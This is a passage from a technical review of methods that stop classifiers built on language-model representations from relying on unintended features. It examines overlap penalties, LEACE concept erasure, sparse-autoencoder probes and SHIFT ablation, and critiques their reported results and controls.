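Suppose the unintended directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the useful information lies along $(0,1)$. The penalty is 0.8 for the weights $(0,1)$, even though they use only useful information, and 1.6 for the weights $(1,0)$. The penalty discourages the unwanted direction more, but it also pushes the useful weight towards zero.

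How much the meanings of the listed directions matter depends on how unevenly those directions are spread. If they were spread evenly, the penalty would be about the same for all weight vectors of the same length. The method would then be ordinary shrinkage, a standard way to stop a classifier from fitting noise, and the 160,000 requests to a language model would have contributed nothing. Part of any improvement in accuracy could therefore come from shrinkage, and penalising the same number of random directions would show how much.

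### Subtracting the same thing twice

The subtraction step treats each unintended feature separately, which causes errors when two of them overlap. Suppose a text's representation $x$ is exactly $v_1$, an unintended direction of length 1. A second unintended direction $v_2$, also of length 1, has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Nothing should remain after subtraction. But the activations are 1 and 0.8, so

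$$x_+=v_1-1\,v_1-0.8\,v_2=-0.8\,v_2$$

The unwanted information remains with its sign reversed, so a classifier can still use it with a negative weight. If the two directions were identical, $x_+$ would equal $-x$, and the subtraction would remove no information.

Training the autoencoder discourages such pairs, because $v_1+0.8\,v_2$ is a poor reconstruction of $v_1$. But it doesn't rule them out, and the autoencoders still have reconstruction errors of 0.23 to 0.34. The size of the problem also depends on how many features the subtraction includes. The printed formula applies only ReLU, so it subtracts a share for every listed feature with a positive dot product. If the code also keeps only the 20 strongest activations, as the autoencoder does, at most 20 features can contribute to the error.

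The penalty can correct this, because the leftover $-0.8\,v_2$ adds nothing to the score if $\theta$ has no overlap with $v_2$. If $\theta$ had no overlap with any listed feature, the subtraction would not change any score, because everything it removes would have zero weight. But when the list spans the space, only a classifier whose weights are all zero meets that condition, so some of the error remains. A developer could avoid subtracting twice by projecting out the span of the listed directions, but if they span the whole space, this would delete the entire representation.

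### Is covariance really out of reach?

Covariance would have detected the hobby, so the case for the overlap penalty depends largely on Wu and colleagues' claim that estimating covariance takes too much data. They give a figure of 38,416 texts for a feature active in 1% of them. The feature would be active in about 384 of those texts, which is enough to estimate its average strength to within a tenth of a standard deviation.

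The derivation targets a quantity that the developer doesn't need to know accurately. Let $z_n$ be the feature's activation on text $n$ and $s_n$ the classifier's score, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar s$ over the $N$ texts. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(z_n-\bar z)\,s_n=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z_n\,(s_n-\bar s)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the feature's average. It contains the average score, which every text helps to estimate.

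Rarity is still a problem because the sum on the right depends on the few texts where the feature is active. Estimating the average score of those texts to within a tenth of the score's standard deviation again takes 384 of them. So 38,416 is a reasonable figure after all, but for estimating this average rather than the earlier quantity.

But these texts need no human labels, because the autoencoder supplies the activations and the classifier supplies the scores. Any relevant text will do. Wu and colleagues had already collected 711,000 chatbot queries, and a feature active in 1% of them would be active in 7,110, more than 18 times the requirement. Most features are rarer than that. With 20 of 65,536 features active on each text, the average feature is active on one text in 3,277, or about 217 of the queries. That gives a margin of 0.13 standard deviations, which is not much worse than the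 target.

The objection is therefore weak for toxicity and reward modelling, but much stronger for diagnosis, where the dataset is tiny and correlations found in general chatbot queries may not hold in conversations between patients and doctors.

A covariance penalty wouldn't make training much slower either. Zafar and colleagues show that for a linear classifier the covariance is a linear function of the weights, so limiting it keeps the training problem *convex*, meaning that it has no false optima to get stuck in. For each feature, a developer could compute the covariance between its activation and the 4,096 coordinates once, then penalise the overlap of $\theta$ with the resulting vector instead of with $w$.

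The number of features is a better argument for the overlap penalty. Among 10,000 features that have no relation to the score, about 500 would fall outside a 95% margin by chance, and a covariance penalty would fit the weights to this noise. The overlap doesn't depend on any texts, so it has no sampling error.

A classifier can also have zero covariance with the sensitive attribute and still use that attribute directly. In the hiring example, the weights $(1,-0.8,1)$ deduct 0.8 from every woman, which gives men and women the same average score and so makes the covariance zero. Zafar and colleagues prevent direct use by leaving the sensitive attribute out of the input. Requiring both zero overlap and zero covariance would also work, and in this example it forces the hobby's weight to zero.

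### Linear concept erasure

Another approach edits the representations so that no linear classifier can use the concept, whatever its weights. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove exactly when this succeeds. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ a label for the concept, such as gender. $X$ *linearly guards* $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ does better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss (a family that includes cross-entropy). Their theorem is that the following conditions are equivalent:

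- $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
- The average representation is the same for every value of $Z$.
- Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$.
- Every linear score has the same average for every value of $Z$.

The main step of the proof is that, for a convex loss, replacing each text's representation with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. If all the groups have the same average, the predictor gives the same answer for every text after this replacement, so even with the original representations it can't beat a constant guess.

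The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), achieves this with a single formula:

$$r(x)=x-M^{+}P\,M\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

$M$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the concept. $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. Of the *affine* edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that guard the concept, this one changes the representations least in average squared distance.

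In the hiring example, applying LEACE to gender sets the gender coordinate to 0.5 for everyone, lowers the hobby coordinate by 0.4 for women and raises it by 0.4 for men. Both groups then average 0.5 on the hobby coordinate, so the weights $(1,0,1)$ give them the same average score without anyone having to identify the hobby as a proxy for gender.

In the same example, the guarantee doesn't stop a nonlinear model from identifying everyone's gender from the hobby coordinate, which is now −0.4 or 0.6 for women and 0.4 or 1.4 for men. Equal averages don't ensure equal acceptance rates either. With the cutoff still at 1, the classifier accepts 45% of the women and 55% of the men.

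The theorem also applies only to the data used to fit the formula. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models' representations of face photographs. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the erased attributes with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, close to guessing, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The linear-probe result is the relevant one for a logistic regression, which is also linear. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines a stronger goal, a representation that contains no information about the concept, so that even a nonlinear classifier cannot recover it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that this is generally infeasible without damaging the representation.

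Even a linear classifier can remain biased after erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. They measured the gap between men and women in the share of people in a profession who were correctly identified. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A developer who uses the method to build a new classifier would also be fitting it on edited representations.

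He and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. If the label and the concept are associated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each label without destroying the linear signal for the label. LEACE equalises the averages over the whole population, whereas the gap compares men and women within a profession. When most nurses in the data are women, a useful score for "nurse" has to be higher for women on average. Equalising the overall averages anyway forces a difference between male and female nurses, or between men and women in other professions.

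Erasing a concept can make a classifier much worse when the concept is strongly associated with the label. In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Erasing the tube reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis reduced it only to 0.865, and the tube was about equally hard to detect with either method for a model given the diagnosis. A developer therefore has to decide what "not using" a concept means before choosing a method.

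LEACE also needs a label for the concept on every text used to fit it, though not on the texts it later edits. Someone therefore has to know in advance that gender matters and record it. The main advantage of Wu and colleagues' procedure is that it needs no such labels, so it can find shortcuts that nobody thought to label.

A developer could in principle combine the two. LEACE also works for concepts measured on a continuous scale if the loss is squared error, so a feature's activation could take the place of a label. The theorem would then cover the activation, not the concept named in the feature's description. This could work for a few sensitive features but not for a list of tens of thousands. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concepts to be erased covary with every direction of the representation. In that example, the only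 edit that meets LEACE's condition replaces every representation with zero.

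## Accuracy on new data

Wu and colleagues test only indirectly whether their penalty stops a classifier from using unintended features. They train the classifier on one collection of texts, test it on another, and take a higher score as a sign that it relies less on cues peculiar to the first. This is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on the baselines, because a penalty can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to what the features mean.

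### Scores on three tasks

For two of the tasks, the test data differ a lot from the training data. The toxicity classifier is trained on HH-RLHF and tested on 2,853 real user queries from ToxicChat. The reward-modelling classifier is trained on pairs of conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and tested on how well it predicts which conversation people preferred in 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark. For the diagnosis task, the training and test data differ little, because they come from the same 529 conversations on the medical platform DingXiangYuan.

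Wu and colleagues ran every method with six random seeds and held back 20% of the training texts to decide when to stop training. Two baselines ask Mistral for the answer. The others train a logistic regression on the raw vectors, and most add a standard safeguard against fitting noise. For example, dropout sets random inputs to zero during training, label smoothing makes the training labels slightly uncertain, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the classifier gets wrong. The table gives F1 scores with standard deviations across the seeds.

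| Method | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Mistral directly | 29.01 ± 0.33 | 59.03 ± 0.39 | 52.43 ± 1.85 |
| Asking Mistral to reason first | 33.74 ± 1.07 | 60.82 ± 0.23 | 49.08 ± 0.70 |
| No safeguard | 40.81 ± 2.79 | 67.26 ± 0.96 | 61.93 ± 5.77 |
| Early stopping | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
| Dropout | 41.43 ± 2.27 | 69.09 ± 0.56 | 64.65 ± 3.30 |
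| Weight regularization | 42.68 ± 2.30 | 69.20 ± 0.99 | 63.93 ± 2.33 |
| Focal loss | 41.25 ± 4.20 | 68.07 ± 1.58 | 64.70 ± 3.39 |
| Label smoothing | 40.44 ± 1.26 | 69.02 ± 0.99 | 65.15 ± 3.61 |
| Spectral regularization | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 64.21 ± 3.81 |
| Full method | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

The gain on toxicity is 5.59 points over the best baseline, far more than variation between seeds could produce. The gain on diagnosis is 3.03 points, but with six runs of each method its standard error is about 2.9 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Wu and colleagues call their method significantly better on all three tasks, but the gain on diagnosis is not statistically significant.

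The gain in reward modelling is less certain. It is consistent across seeds, but at 0.97 points it amounts to 29 of the 2,985 test pairs, and every seed used the same pairs. A different sample of 2,985 pairs would move a score near 72% by about 0.8 points. The difference between two methods tested on the same pairs would probably move less, but calculating how much requires the number of pairs on which the methods give different answers, which the published results don't include.

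There is also a problem with the toxicity figures. Wu and colleagues say that 7.33% of the test queries are toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.67% accurate. Their own classifier is only 75.62% accurate, and they reasonably ask readers to look at F1 instead. But these numbers can't all be right. If $T$ is the number of toxic queries the classifier catches and $E$ is its total number of mistakes, then

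$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+E}$$

If 7.33% of the queries are toxic, the set contains 209 toxic queries. An accuracy of 75.62% means about 696 mistakes, so even if the classifier caught all 209, its F1 would be only 37.5%. An F1 of 50.38% at this accuracy requires at least 353 toxic queries, or 12.4% of the set.

Every trained classifier in the table has an impossibly high F1 for the same reason. The scores also can't be averages over the toxic and harmless classes, because the two prompting baselines would then have to score much higher than they do. The most likely explanation is that 7.33% is the share of toxic messages in ToxicChat as a whole, and that the 2,853 queries are a subset with a higher share. The ranking of the methods would then still hold, but a classifier that never flags anything would be at most 87.6% accurate.

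### Which part of the method helps

Wu and colleagues also ran *ablations*, versions of the method with one part missing:

| Version | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |
| No second round of autoencoder training | 49.45 ± 0.67 | 70.90 ± 0.19 | 63.33 ± 9.16 |
| Subtraction but no penalty | 40.78 ± 2.50 | 67.54 ± 1.26 | 64.14 ± 4.15 |
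| Early stopping only | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |

Subtracting the unintended features from the representations does not improve the score by itself. On toxicity the score is the same as with early stopping, and on reward modelling it is 1.5 points lower. The score improves only when the penalty is added. No version uses the penalty without the subtraction, so the subtraction may be unnecessary.

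Wu and colleagues conclude that deleting a feature leaves its indirect influence in place and that the penalty removes that influence. This is possible for proxies whose directions overlap with a listed direction, but ordinary shrinkage would also explain the pattern.

Two of the baselines, weight regularization and spectral regularization, are also forms of shrinkage. Weight regularization penalises the length of the weight vector. Spectral regularization penalises the most that a weight matrix can stretch an input. A logistic regression has only one weight vector, and the most it can stretch an input is its own length, so the two baselines penalise essentially the same quantity. Yet their scores differ by 2.1 points on toxicity and 2.3 on reward modelling, which is more than twice the full method's lead on reward modelling. Small differences in how a developer applies shrinkage can evidently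 change scores by that much.

The baselines also seem to have had much weaker shrinkage. The largest coefficient Wu and colleagues tried for either baseline was 0.01, while their own penalty has $\beta=3$ and adds up the overlaps with every listed feature. In 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between a weight vector and a random unit vector averages about 1.2% of the weight vector's length, so the penalty for a list of 10,000 random directions would be about 375 times that length. If the code averages the overlaps instead, the penalty would be 0.037 times the length, still nearly four times the baselines' maximum coefficient. The comparison is rough, since real features are not spread evenly and the baselines may penalise the squared length. Still, it suggests that nobody has compared the method with an equally strong penalty that ignores meaning.

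The best control would penalise the same number of features, drawn at random from the same autoencoder, at the same $\beta$. Any advantage of the full method over this control would have to come from GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Wu and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random directions, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

Two other results are consistent with the shrinkage explanation but don't prove it. Without the second round of training, nearly half of the features never activate on the toxicity data, but the method keeps 90% of its gain over early stopping. Scores also vary much less between seeds with the penalty than without it on toxicity and reward modelling, though not on diagnosis. Any strong penalty that leaves the classifier little freedom would reduce this variation.

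The reward modelling result is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the choice of $\beta$. The headline score of 72.44% is the highest that Wu and colleagues plot across different values of $\beta$. They report that the score stays at or above 70% over a wide range of values. Those scores all beat early stopping, but the lowest are below the 71.47% that spectral regularization achieves.

A fair comparison should also account for the extra information the method uses. GPT-4o-mini reads a human guideline and contributes tens of thousands of judgements, whereas the prompting baselines rely on Mistral, a weaker model. The method needs roughly 160,000 requests for toxicity, enough to label the whole test set 56 times. A developer could instead have GPT-4o-mini label a fresh sample of real chatbot queries and train an ordinary probe on those. This might work better, since Lin and colleagues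 gained much by training on ToxicChat itself instead of older datasets.

### Probes trained on the features themselves

There is much more evidence on feature probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests them on 113 binary classification tasks, including detecting toxic chats from ToxicChat and telling whether a headline made the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. The researchers expected feature probes to do well when the training data are poor, because if each feature stands for a concept, a probe that uses only a few features has fewer ways to fit noise.

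They took the last token's vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and ran it through published autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five kinds of raw probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the vector, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

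The main test, which Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a developer choosing among methods. The developer trains all the raw probes, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and records its AUC on the test data. They then repeat the process with feature probes added to the choices. If the feature probes are useful, the second test score should be higher on average. This guards against the common mistake of training many feature probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

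With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the developer would pick a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- **Little data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
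- **Shifted inputs:** eight tasks with altered test texts. Three have texts in another language, three have altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two are deliberately extreme versions of standard language tests.

Feature probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. For wrong labels and shifted texts, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression on the raw vectors. The feature probe often did worse on the shifted texts, even though features that track real concepts should help most there.

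The toolkit test could be unfair to feature probes, because adding several of them gives the developer more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but feature probes also did worse when the researchers directly compared the best probe of each type. The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where they repeated every condition except the shifted inputs.

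### Pruning features that look irrelevant

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an idea similar to the one behind Wu and colleagues' method on three of the shifted tasks. They built a probe on the eight features that best separated the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature, and OpenAI's o1 model ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then removed the features in order, starting with the least relevant. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in Wu and colleagues' procedure, o1 had information about the kind of shift to expect.

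Pruning the probes from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, pruning almost certainly lowered the AUC by 0.077, a larger change than either gain. The main text says that the AUC "increases by 0.077", but concludes from this that the probe needs all eight features. The appendix says that pruning failed on this task, and the caption to the relevant plot says that only two tasks improved.

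The task with the 0.024 gain was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The top-ranked feature, which Claude described as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

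This failure matters for any method that judges features by their descriptions. The description was accurate for English text, and o1 was right to call the feature relevant, but the description omitted that the feature depends on the language. Pruning can't fix this, because a sensible judge would keep the feature that fails on French.

On the same task, the feature that o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.648. Including this one feature lowers the correlation between o1's ranking and the ranking by French AUC from 0.75 to 0.17. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that either the feature's description is poor or the feature happens to pick up a quirk of the French test set.

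Wrong descriptions also occur on ordinary data. One feature identifies places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as the names of researchers and scientific authors. A developer building a classifier for Italian places would probably penalise this feature under Wu and colleagues' rule. Another feature, supposedly about mathematical or programming notation, separates the classes almost perfectly in three news-topic tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts. A judge would be right to reject that feature, but if the judge did so because of its description, the developer would learn nothing about the texts' lengths.

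Features did help the researchers find problems in their datasets. In a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, one useful feature responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then found that the machine-written texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could have found this shortcut without an autoencoder, because the raw probe also gave its highest scores mostly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

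The result for features is slightly better on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to disagree with many of the labels, so the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. The majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only this feature was right more often than a 128-feature probe, which in turn beat the raw probe. A classifier with a single input has little capacity to learn mistakes in the labels. But testing only on mislabelled sentences favours classifiers that disagree with the labels more often. The three classifiers were about equally accurate when measured against the models' votes on all the sentences.

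### Reading every token instead of the last

Some earlier work, including Anthropic's on classifying bioweapons prompts, had found an advantage for feature probes. Anthropic's classifier used features from every token of the prompt, while the probes described so far use only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave their feature probes the maximum activation of each feature over the whole text. On a random sample of 60 datasets, the share on which feature probes beat the raw ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

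But the raw probes still used only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate would be a poor remedy, because single coordinates have no particular meaning. The researchers instead trained a raw probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$s=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe measures in each token. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. When this probe was added to the choices, the feature probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent benefit of features had come from using more of the text. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the AUC was 0.722 for the last-token raw probe, 0.788 for the best feature probe, and 0.812 for the new raw probe.

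This comparison helps explain the most favourable results for feature probes. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied three safety tasks: detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, detecting harmful prompts, and detecting toxic text in several languages. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting values for all features. On Gemma 2 models, these probes generally beat both a word-based classifier and a raw probe, and many had an F1 above 80%.

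The raw probe again used only the last token, while the feature-based classifier used the whole text, so any difference in accuracy could come from the features, the extra text, or both. The comparison didn't include a raw probe that used every token, which would have helped separate these effects. The word-based classifier also used the whole text but was less accurate, which shows that the features contain more information than a list of words.

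Gallifant and colleagues also tested transfer between languages, the same kind of shift on which the living-room feature failed. A feature probe trained on English toxicity data had an F1 15% to 20% lower on other languages than probes trained directly on those languages. Probes using the full set of features produced the highest individual scores, but their results varied more than those of raw probes. On average, probes with a few selected features did better than those with the full set. These transfer results are more encouraging than the collapse on "living room", perhaps because toxicity involves many features, some of which may respond to the same idea in several languages.

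### Why learned features fail on new combinations

Feature probes could in principle handle shifts better than raw probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are present in a text. A linear method needs about 20,000 coordinates to recover them, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about 920. A typical language model's representations have 4,096 coordinates, so a good nonlinear method might recover concepts that a linear probe can't.

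The test used artificial data whose true concepts and directions were known. The label depended on one concept, and certain combinations of concepts never occurred in training. If that concept always appears with a second one in the training data, a probe can learn the shortcut of detecting the second one instead. Test data that pair the first concept with a third reveal the mistake.

The researchers supplied the true directions and calculated which few of them best rebuilt each data point. A classifier using the results was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Features from a sparse autoencoder had no consistent advantage over the raw vectors. The researchers kept the autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with the slower point-by-point calculation. This barely helped, so the main problem was the directions, many of which pointed the wrong way.

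An older technique for learning directions did better with up to 500 concepts. It was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a raw probe. With thousands of concepts, it too failed to find the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that separating a representation into concepts is a sound idea, but that current methods don't learn the concepts well enough.

This also matters for Wu and colleagues' penalty, which depends entirely on the learned directions. If the direction labelled "appointment date" is partly wrong, a classifier can avoid the penalty and still use the date.

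There is less evidence from real language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, feature probes averaged 94.63% accuracy, raw probes 95.62%, and the older technique 95.79%. These tests used new texts of the same kind as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts, so the result on artificial data has still not been tested directly on real text.

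Better training can make features somewhat more robust. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) note that autoencoders exploit words that often occur together. This can lead to *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one to some inputs. For example, a feature that should respond to every word starting with S may respond only to the short ones. A developer who penalised that feature would leave the classifier free to use the longer ones.

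As a remedy, they replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the text enters the language model, and train the autoencoder on the resulting vectors. This breaks up some of the habitual combinations. With 20 active features per token, it reduced absorption in both models they tested. It also raised the average AUC on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, though raw probes still did better on both models.

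### Differences in design

These experiments seem to conflict, but they test different things:

| | Wu and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the classifier | Raw vector minus unintended features | Up to 128 selected features | All features, converted to 0 or 1 |
| Use of descriptions | To choose what to penalise | To explain probes and prune three of them | None in training |
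| Range of tasks | 3 | 113, of which 8 have shifted test data | Safety tasks, including toxicity in several languages |
| Strongest raw baseline | Last token, with shrinkage | Learned weights over all tokens | Last token |
| Result | Better on two tasks, unclear on the third | No overall advantage | Features usually better |

Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues could both be right. A feature probe loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, along with every feature outside the selected few, whereas the penalised classifier keeps nearly all of the raw vector. An autoencoder could therefore be too inaccurate to replace the vector but still accurate enough to identify a few directions to avoid. The negative results still weaken the case for the penalty, because they show that descriptions can be wrong and that a relevant feature can fail when the data shifts.

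Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues both trained probes on features, so their results do conflict. The weaker raw baseline is the most obvious explanation for Gallifant and colleagues' favourable result, but it may not be the only one. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both teams examined probes that read the whole text, but the studies differ in their models, data and selection of features. Converting activations to 0 or 1 probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and their feature probes got worse. The number of tasks may also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues' feature probes won on some of the 113 datasets, so a study of only a few tasks could happen to choose favourable ones.

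For a developer who already knows what to predict, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned raw probe and comparing any alternative with it on the same number of labels. They see a better case for autoencoders when a developer wants to explore many questions with one set of features. Wu and colleagues' method falls between these cases, because the developer knows the label but not the shortcuts. The eight shifted datasets would be a good test of it. A developer could train one classifier with the judged list of features, another with a random list of the same length, and a third with a simple length penalty tuned over a much wider range, then compare how well they perform under the shift.

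## Experiments that remove or change a suspected feature

A higher score on new data doesn't show that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut. Plain shrinkage can raise the score by itself, or the classifier may have switched to another shortcut that happens to work on the test data. The score can also fall when the classifier improves. If a hospital's name predicts the diagnosis in both the training and test data, a classifier that stops using the name will score lower.

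For a more direct test, researchers who already know of a shortcut can test the classifier on data where that shortcut no longer predicts the label. Otherwise, they can remove the suspected feature from the model's internal vectors or from the text and record whether the output changes.

### Correlation and reliance

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish a feature's correlation with a label in the data from a classifier's reliance on that feature. A feature correlates with a label if the label is more common in texts with the feature than in texts generally. A classifier relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the classifier's output.

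The main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Negation words such as "never" appear in the second sentence of 32% of the contradictions but about 14% of the other pairs. A classifier could exploit this difference, but we can't tell from the percentages whether it does, because they describe only the dataset.

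Correlation also does not show whether a feature is a shortcut. The word "fever" correlates with pneumonia, and a good classifier should probably use it. To call a feature a learned shortcut, an auditor needs evidence that the classifier relies on it and a judgement, which no experiment can provide, that the reliance is unwanted.

### SHIFT: biographies in which gender predicts profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a case where a classifier could get every training label right from gender alone. Their training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, taken from Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

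They compared the classifier's outputs on the test set with the profession labels and then with the gender labels. A classifier that used only gender would score 50% on profession and 100% on gender. One that used only profession would score 100% and 50%. If $s$ is the average accuracy on the two groups that match the training data and $u$ the average accuracy on female professors and male nurses, the two scores are

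$$P=\frac{s+u}{2},\qquad G=\frac{s+(1-u)}{2}$$

so $s=P+G-\tfrac12$ and $u=P-G+\tfrac12$. Their first classifier used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender. It was therefore right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the others.

Their method for correcting the classifier, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

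1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's loss on the training texts.
2. Have people inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. *Ablate* the irrelevant features, which here means setting their activations to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the final linear classifier on the same biased training texts.

The first step measures reliance. If $m(x)$ is the classifier's loss on text $x$ and $a_c$ is the activation of feature $c$, the effect of ablating the feature is

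$$\mathrm{IE}_c(x)=m(x\mid a_c=0)-m(x)\approx -a_c\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and the derivative is −0.3, ablating it should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues use the approximation because their autoencoders, one for each part of each layer, have about 620,000 features in total for Pythia. Running the model again for every feature would take far too long, but a single calculation gives the derivatives for many features. The simple version underestimates effects in the early layers, so they average the derivative over ten points between the feature's full activation and zero.

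This search left 67 features. The researchers inspected them on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

SHIFT finds which features the classifier uses before people judge their relevance. Wu and colleagues instead have a language model rate every feature that is active on the task's texts, and they never measure which ones the classifier uses. SHIFT's order leaves people few enough features to read, and it doesn't change irrelevant features that the classifier ignores.

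| Version of the classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
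| Best-case neurons ablated | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Best-case features ablated | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

All figures are percentages, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers are about as accurate on profession as classifiers trained on balanced data.

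The retraining result is the most convincing of these. Gender alone still predicts every training label, so a classifier with easy access to gender would probably go back to using it. Instead, profession accuracy rose and gender accuracy stayed near 50%. The ablation must have made gender harder for the classifier to use than profession. It may not have removed gender from the representation altogether, so a probe trained to find gender might still succeed.

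Gender accuracy near 50% can be misleading on its own. A classifier that is always right about men and guesses at random about women has a gender accuracy of exactly 50%, even though it treats the two very differently. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem. Before retraining, SHIFT on Gemma has a gender accuracy of 51.5% but is right only half the time for its worst group.

### The controls

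In the best-case controls, Marks and colleagues used the labels of the balanced data to choose the features that contributed most to gender accuracy. A developer with such labels would hardly need SHIFT, so the controls serve as a benchmark for the human judgements. On Pythia, removing the features that people chose gave the same profession accuracy as removing the best-case features, but on Gemma the accuracy was 4.8 points lower.

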